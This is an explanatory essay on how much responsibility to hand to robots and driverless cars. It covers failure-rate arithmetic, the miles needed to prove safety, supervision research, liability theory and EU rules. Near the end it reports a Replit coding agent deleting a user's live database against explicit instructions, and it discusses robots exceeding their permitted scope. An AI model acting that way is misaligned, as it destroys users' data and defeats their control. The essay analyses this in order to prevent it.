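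Progress on robot hands would matter even if models stopped improving. A cheap hand that can feel a glass slipping and lasts for 10,000 hours would count against Brooks's forecast for 2036. If no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can handle the stairs and clutter of ordinary homes by 2030, even his dates for household robots will have been too early.

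## How much responsibility can be handed to such machines

Companies and households have to decide what robots may do long before anyone knows which forecast was right. The decision should depend on how often the robot fails, how bad a failure is, and whether somebody can catch and undo it in time. A robot that gets one item in five wrong can still sort laundry, because a person can pull out a misplaced red sock before the wash starts. But giving people insulin may still be too dangerous a job for a robot that fails only once in 10,000 attempts.

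### A robot that does thirty tasks a day

The rule can be written as a formula:

expected harm = N × f × (1 − c) × s

Here N is the number of tasks, f is the chance that the machine fails at one, c is the share of failures that somebody catches in time, and s is the average harm from a failure that nobody catches.

Suppose a home robot does 30 tasks a day and succeeds at 99% of them. It would fail about 110 times a year, mostly by dropping a towel or putting a cup in the wrong cupboard. Suppose also that one failure in 1,000 injures someone, even though people catch some failures in time. The average owner would wait about nine years for an injury and might well consider the robot safe. But 100,000 such robots would injure about 11,000 people a year.

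| Change to the robots | Failures per robot per year | Share of failures that injure | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 99.9% reliability | 11 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Limits on force and speed | 110 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Both | 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 110 |

The tenfold benefit of the limits is an assumption, but physics makes a large benefit plausible. A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so an arm at a quarter of the speed hits someone with a sixteenth of the energy. The movement takes four times as long, but the robot needs to slow down only when people are near.

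Limits such as a cap on a robot arm's force usually take much less work than raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%. To raise reliability that far, developers have to find and fix many kinds of failure, and by the rule of three they need 3,000 flawless trials to confirm the result. They can check a force limit by pressing the arm against a gauge. If a simple controller separate from the learned policy enforces the limit, the limit also holds in situations nobody foresaw.

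That partly answers a complaint from the Boston robotics summit. John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots stick to narrow jobs such as cleaning floors, told NDTV that robots running on learned models were "nowhere close" to the required safety levels, because even their builders can't fully see why they act as they do. But people can know how hard a robot's motors can push without understanding the learned model that controls them.

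Limiting a robot's force doesn't prevent harm that takes no force. A slow, gentle robot can still leave the gas on or pour bleach into a drinking glass. The owner needs other limits for those tasks, such as a stove the robot can't turn on.

The robots would do about 1.1 billion tasks a year, so the 11,000 injuries would amount to about one per 100,000 tasks. People also burn and cut themselves doing chores. If they do so more often than that at the same chores, the robots would reduce injuries.

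### Ruling out rare harm

Injuries at that rate would soon show up in the data, but deaths are much harder to measure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

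A fleet could be much safer than human drivers and still fail this test. One with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people usually takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take about 500 years. Injury rates are easier to test, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is no worse than the human one. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are therefore strong evidence about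 injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

All these calculations assume that nothing changes during the test. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who says the inference holds only if both the system and the way people use it stay the same. In practice, both change. For example, after the software release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, earlier miles were poor evidence of how the cars would behave around those buses. If a company updated its software every month and wanted to drive 275 million miles on each version, it would need about 15,000 cars driving around the clock.

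The evidence weakens in the same way when the setting changes. A million miles on dry roads in Phoenix are weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle a flooded road in San Antonio.

Old evidence still has some value after an update. If engineers changed only the part that reads traffic lights, the record of the brakes still applies, and they can replay thousands of old situations in simulation to look for new mistakes. Developers can also count minor crashes, which are common enough to measure, and infer the number of serious ones. But this assumes that minor and serious crashes occur in the same proportion for machines as for people, which may not be true of a computer that brakes very well but occasionally drives into deep water.

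Outsiders often can't calculate how many crashes a company's driverless cars have per mile. American companies have to report the crashes but not the miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. The institute, which insurers fund, says it is impossible to know the crash rates of companies that don't.

The same problem would affect household robots. To show that its robots kill someone less than once in 100 million tasks, a company would need 300 million tasks without a death. At 30 tasks per robot per day, a test fleet of 100 robots would take 274 years, while 100,000 robots in people's homes would take 100 days. The company would therefore have to sell the robots before it could get the best evidence that they were safe enough to sell. Kalra and Paddock reach a similar conclusion about cars. They recommend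 pilot studies, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

### Delegating within limits

Until that evidence exists, owners can restrict what the machine does, for example by stating an operational design domain and keeping the machine inside it. This works best when the machine can easily check the boundary. Software can use a map to apply Waymo's ban on flood-prone fast roads, for instance. A rule against entering deep water would have helped less in San Antonio, because the car had misjudged the water. Similarly, a home robot can easily follow the rule "stay on the ground floor", but to "keep away from toddlers" it may have to recognise a toddler behind a sofa.

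Another way is to separate the machine from people. Amazon can keep its staff out of reach of Vulcan's arm, so that a dropped box may damage stock but won't injure anyone. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains that the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to travel safely within a defined working area, enforced by physical borders or obstacle detection. A fence is more dependable than obstacle detection because it doesn't have to recognise anything. Few people will fence off their kitchen, but they could have the robot work while they are out. The robot then can't hit anyone, but nobody is there to notice if something starts to burn.

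A third option is for the machine to call for help. Suppose the 100,000 home robots ask a remote worker about 5% of their tasks, and each request takes two minutes. That makes 150,000 requests a day, enough to fill 625 eight-hour shifts. If the calls prevent nine failures in ten, each robot's failures fall from 110 a year to 11. Many owners would find that worthwhile, but calling for help prevents only the failures that the robot detects in advance, and a storm or a power cut could produce more requests than the staff can answer.

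The robot could also ask before any step that nobody can undo, such as throwing away a pile of papers. It needs a list of such steps but doesn't need to judge its own uncertainty accurately, so the rule can still work when the robot is confidently wrong.

Finally, a company can give the machine more authority in stages. The table shows a company that starts with 100 robots and multiplies the fleet by ten after each month without an injury. The last column is based on an assumed true rate of one injury in 100,000 tasks, as in the example above.

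| Robots | Tasks in a month | Injury rate ruled out by an injury-free month | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 9 million | 1 in 3 million | 90 |
| 100,000 | 90 million | 1 in 30 million | 900 |

The company has a 41% chance of avoiding injuries in the first month, but almost no chance of avoiding them in a month with 1,000 robots. It would learn about the problem after roughly ten injuries instead of 900. The scheme fails if owners don't report injuries, if the company changes the software between stages, or if the first customers are enthusiasts with tidy flats and no children.

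### Can a person supervise the machine?

Several of these schemes depend on a person who watches the machine or answers its questions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong but gets little practice at the work. The operator also has to watch a system in which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cites evidence that even motivated people can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour.

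Later experiments mostly support her. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If supervisors missed failures at the same rates, a machine that improved from failing at half its tasks to failing at 1% would reduce undetected failures from 3.5% of tasks to 0.3%. The machine would fail fifty times less often, but undetected failures would become only about twelve times rarer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in a follow-up that most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could take back a hasty answer, which is another reason to make decisions reversible.

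Partly automated cars produce a similar problem on the road. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The drivers learned to respond to the car's attention reminders in time to stop the alarm from escalating, but responding in time doesn't mean they were watching the road.

People may also look carefully and still believe the machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. An inexperienced supervisor may therefore add very little protection against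 the machine's errors.

People over-trust even robots that have just failed. In a staged fire at an American university in 2016, all 26 volunteers followed a robot guide, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The volunteers may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, so people would probably trust a robot less in a real fire.

Supervision can still help, but these results suggest giving people a different job from watching a screen. Supervisors are more likely to help if the machine stops safely before requesting their input, and if they have time to think and can form an opinion before seeing what the machine proposes. Employers can also test supervisors' attention with occasional fake failures, as airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

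A company still can't put the full value of c into the formula just because it has hired someone to watch. It has to measure how many failures that person catches.

### Who answers for the failure?

An owner who lets a robot cook dinner hands over the task but not the responsibility for a kitchen fire, because the robot can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed for harm done by a machine that learns. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. Such a machine follows rules that its makers didn't write and may not be able to predict. Matthias reasoned that neither the maker nor the operator therefore has the required control, and that the machine can't be blamed instead because it isn't a moral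 agent. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The argument's weak step is inferring that a developer who could not predict an action had no relevant control over it. A developer may not know which glass a robot will break, but can learn from tests that it breaks one in a hundred. The developer then decides whether to sell the robot, where it may work, how hard it can push and what to tell the buyer. Dog owners are responsible for bites on a similar basis, even if they could not have predicted the particular bite. Most of the robots in this dispute also do their learning before the company sells them or installs an update, so the company can test each version first.

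Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation. Suppose a company tests thoroughly, sets sensible limits, and one robot in a million still hurts someone in a way nobody could have anticipated. The company can pay the victim even if it did nothing wrong. People already accept this for the rare side effects of vaccines.

A more practical worry is that people will blame whoever was closest to the machine. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She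 had neglected her job, but Uber had designed it, and it was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for the rest of the system.

Robots will often involve more parties than that car did. One company may supply the model, another the arm and a third the gripper, while a customer trains the system on its own demonstrations. If each can blame the others, the victim may struggle to find out whom to sue.

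### What the law and the standards require

European law is starting to deal with this, though much of it isn't yet in force or isn't yet written.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines before sale | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
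| AI requirements for machinery | Risks specific to AI, including human oversight | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft |

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to answering Matthias. An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The maker of a faulty component can be liable along with the maker of the whole robot. Anyone who substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. This might include some customers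 who retrain a robot themselves.

The directive also helps victims prove their case. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect exists unless the company rebuts the presumption. Makers can't escape liability for software updates within their control, or for failing to supply an update that safety required. They also can't ask buyers to sign away their rights.

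Matthias's gap could still arise under one exemption, which lets a company avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A maker might try this defence after a robot responds bizarrely to an event that nobody foresaw. Its success may depend on the country, since Finland excludes the defence and Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm counted only three of the 27 member states that had finished writing the directive into national law.

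The Machinery Regulation is meant to prevent injuries rather than compensate for them. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an independent body will have to assess some safety components that use machine learning before they are sold. These are components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, such as a learned system that stops a machine's arm when it detects a hand. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation never defines self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a network that learned everything before sale and no longer changes. The wording may still encourage makers to put safety functions in a simple, conventional controller, as in the force-limit example.

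The AI Act's rule on human oversight will reach robots indirectly. It requires designers of high-risk AI systems to let people understand a system's limits, interrupt it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It also moved machinery out of the main part of those rules, so the European Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. How much protection they provide will depend on wording the Commission has yet to settle, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes. The evidence from the radiologists suggests that telling supervisors about over-reliance won't be enough by itself.

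Technical standards turn these general duties into measurable requirements. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the force and pressure limits from an earlier document on robots that work beside people, and replaced the term "cobot" with "collaborative applications", according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*. The new term is more accurate because safety depends on how a robot is used, and even an arm that moves gently is unsafe when it holds a knife.

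Older safety standards don't fit humanoids because most assume that a robot is fixed or stays stable without power, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out. An industrial arm can cut its power in an emergency, but a walking robot that does so may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028.

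Even then, the standard won't cover the home robot in the example. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as the one for personal care robots. Until the balancing standard exists, users bear the risk of injuries and damage when a humanoid falls, according to the trade article *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. In the EU, the liability directive should shift some of that risk to makers, but it doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so a factory couldn't use it to claim for damage to a machine when a humanoid falls on it.

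### Competence and staying within scope

A robot should not automatically get more authority as it becomes better at handling novelty. A more capable machine fails less often, but it can also find more ways to complete a task, including ways its owner never permitted.

Generalist's robot took the paper off a covered bowl without being shown how, which was useful. The same resourcefulness would be dangerous if the obstacle were a child lock on a cupboard of cleaning products, whereas a less capable robot would get stuck at the lock.

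In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions. More capable agents can do more damage when they exceed their limits, so developers should test more carefully whether those agents stay within them.

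Ordinary success rates don't count this kind of failure. If a robot breaks a lock to fetch the salt and then cooks a perfect dinner, a tester who checks only the dinner will record a success. Suppose the 100,000 home robots overstep their permission in one task in 10,000. They would do so 300 times a day, and raising their success rate at chores from 99% to 99.9% might not reduce that number.

Testers should measure whether a robot obeys restrictions separately from whether it completes its task. They could put an ingredient that a recipe needs in a cupboard marked off limits, tell the robot not to open the cupboard, and count how often it does. A robot that leaves the dish unfinished and asks for the ingredient would fail the usual cooking test but pass this one. If opening the cupboard could hurt someone, the owner should also fit a lock that the robot can't open.
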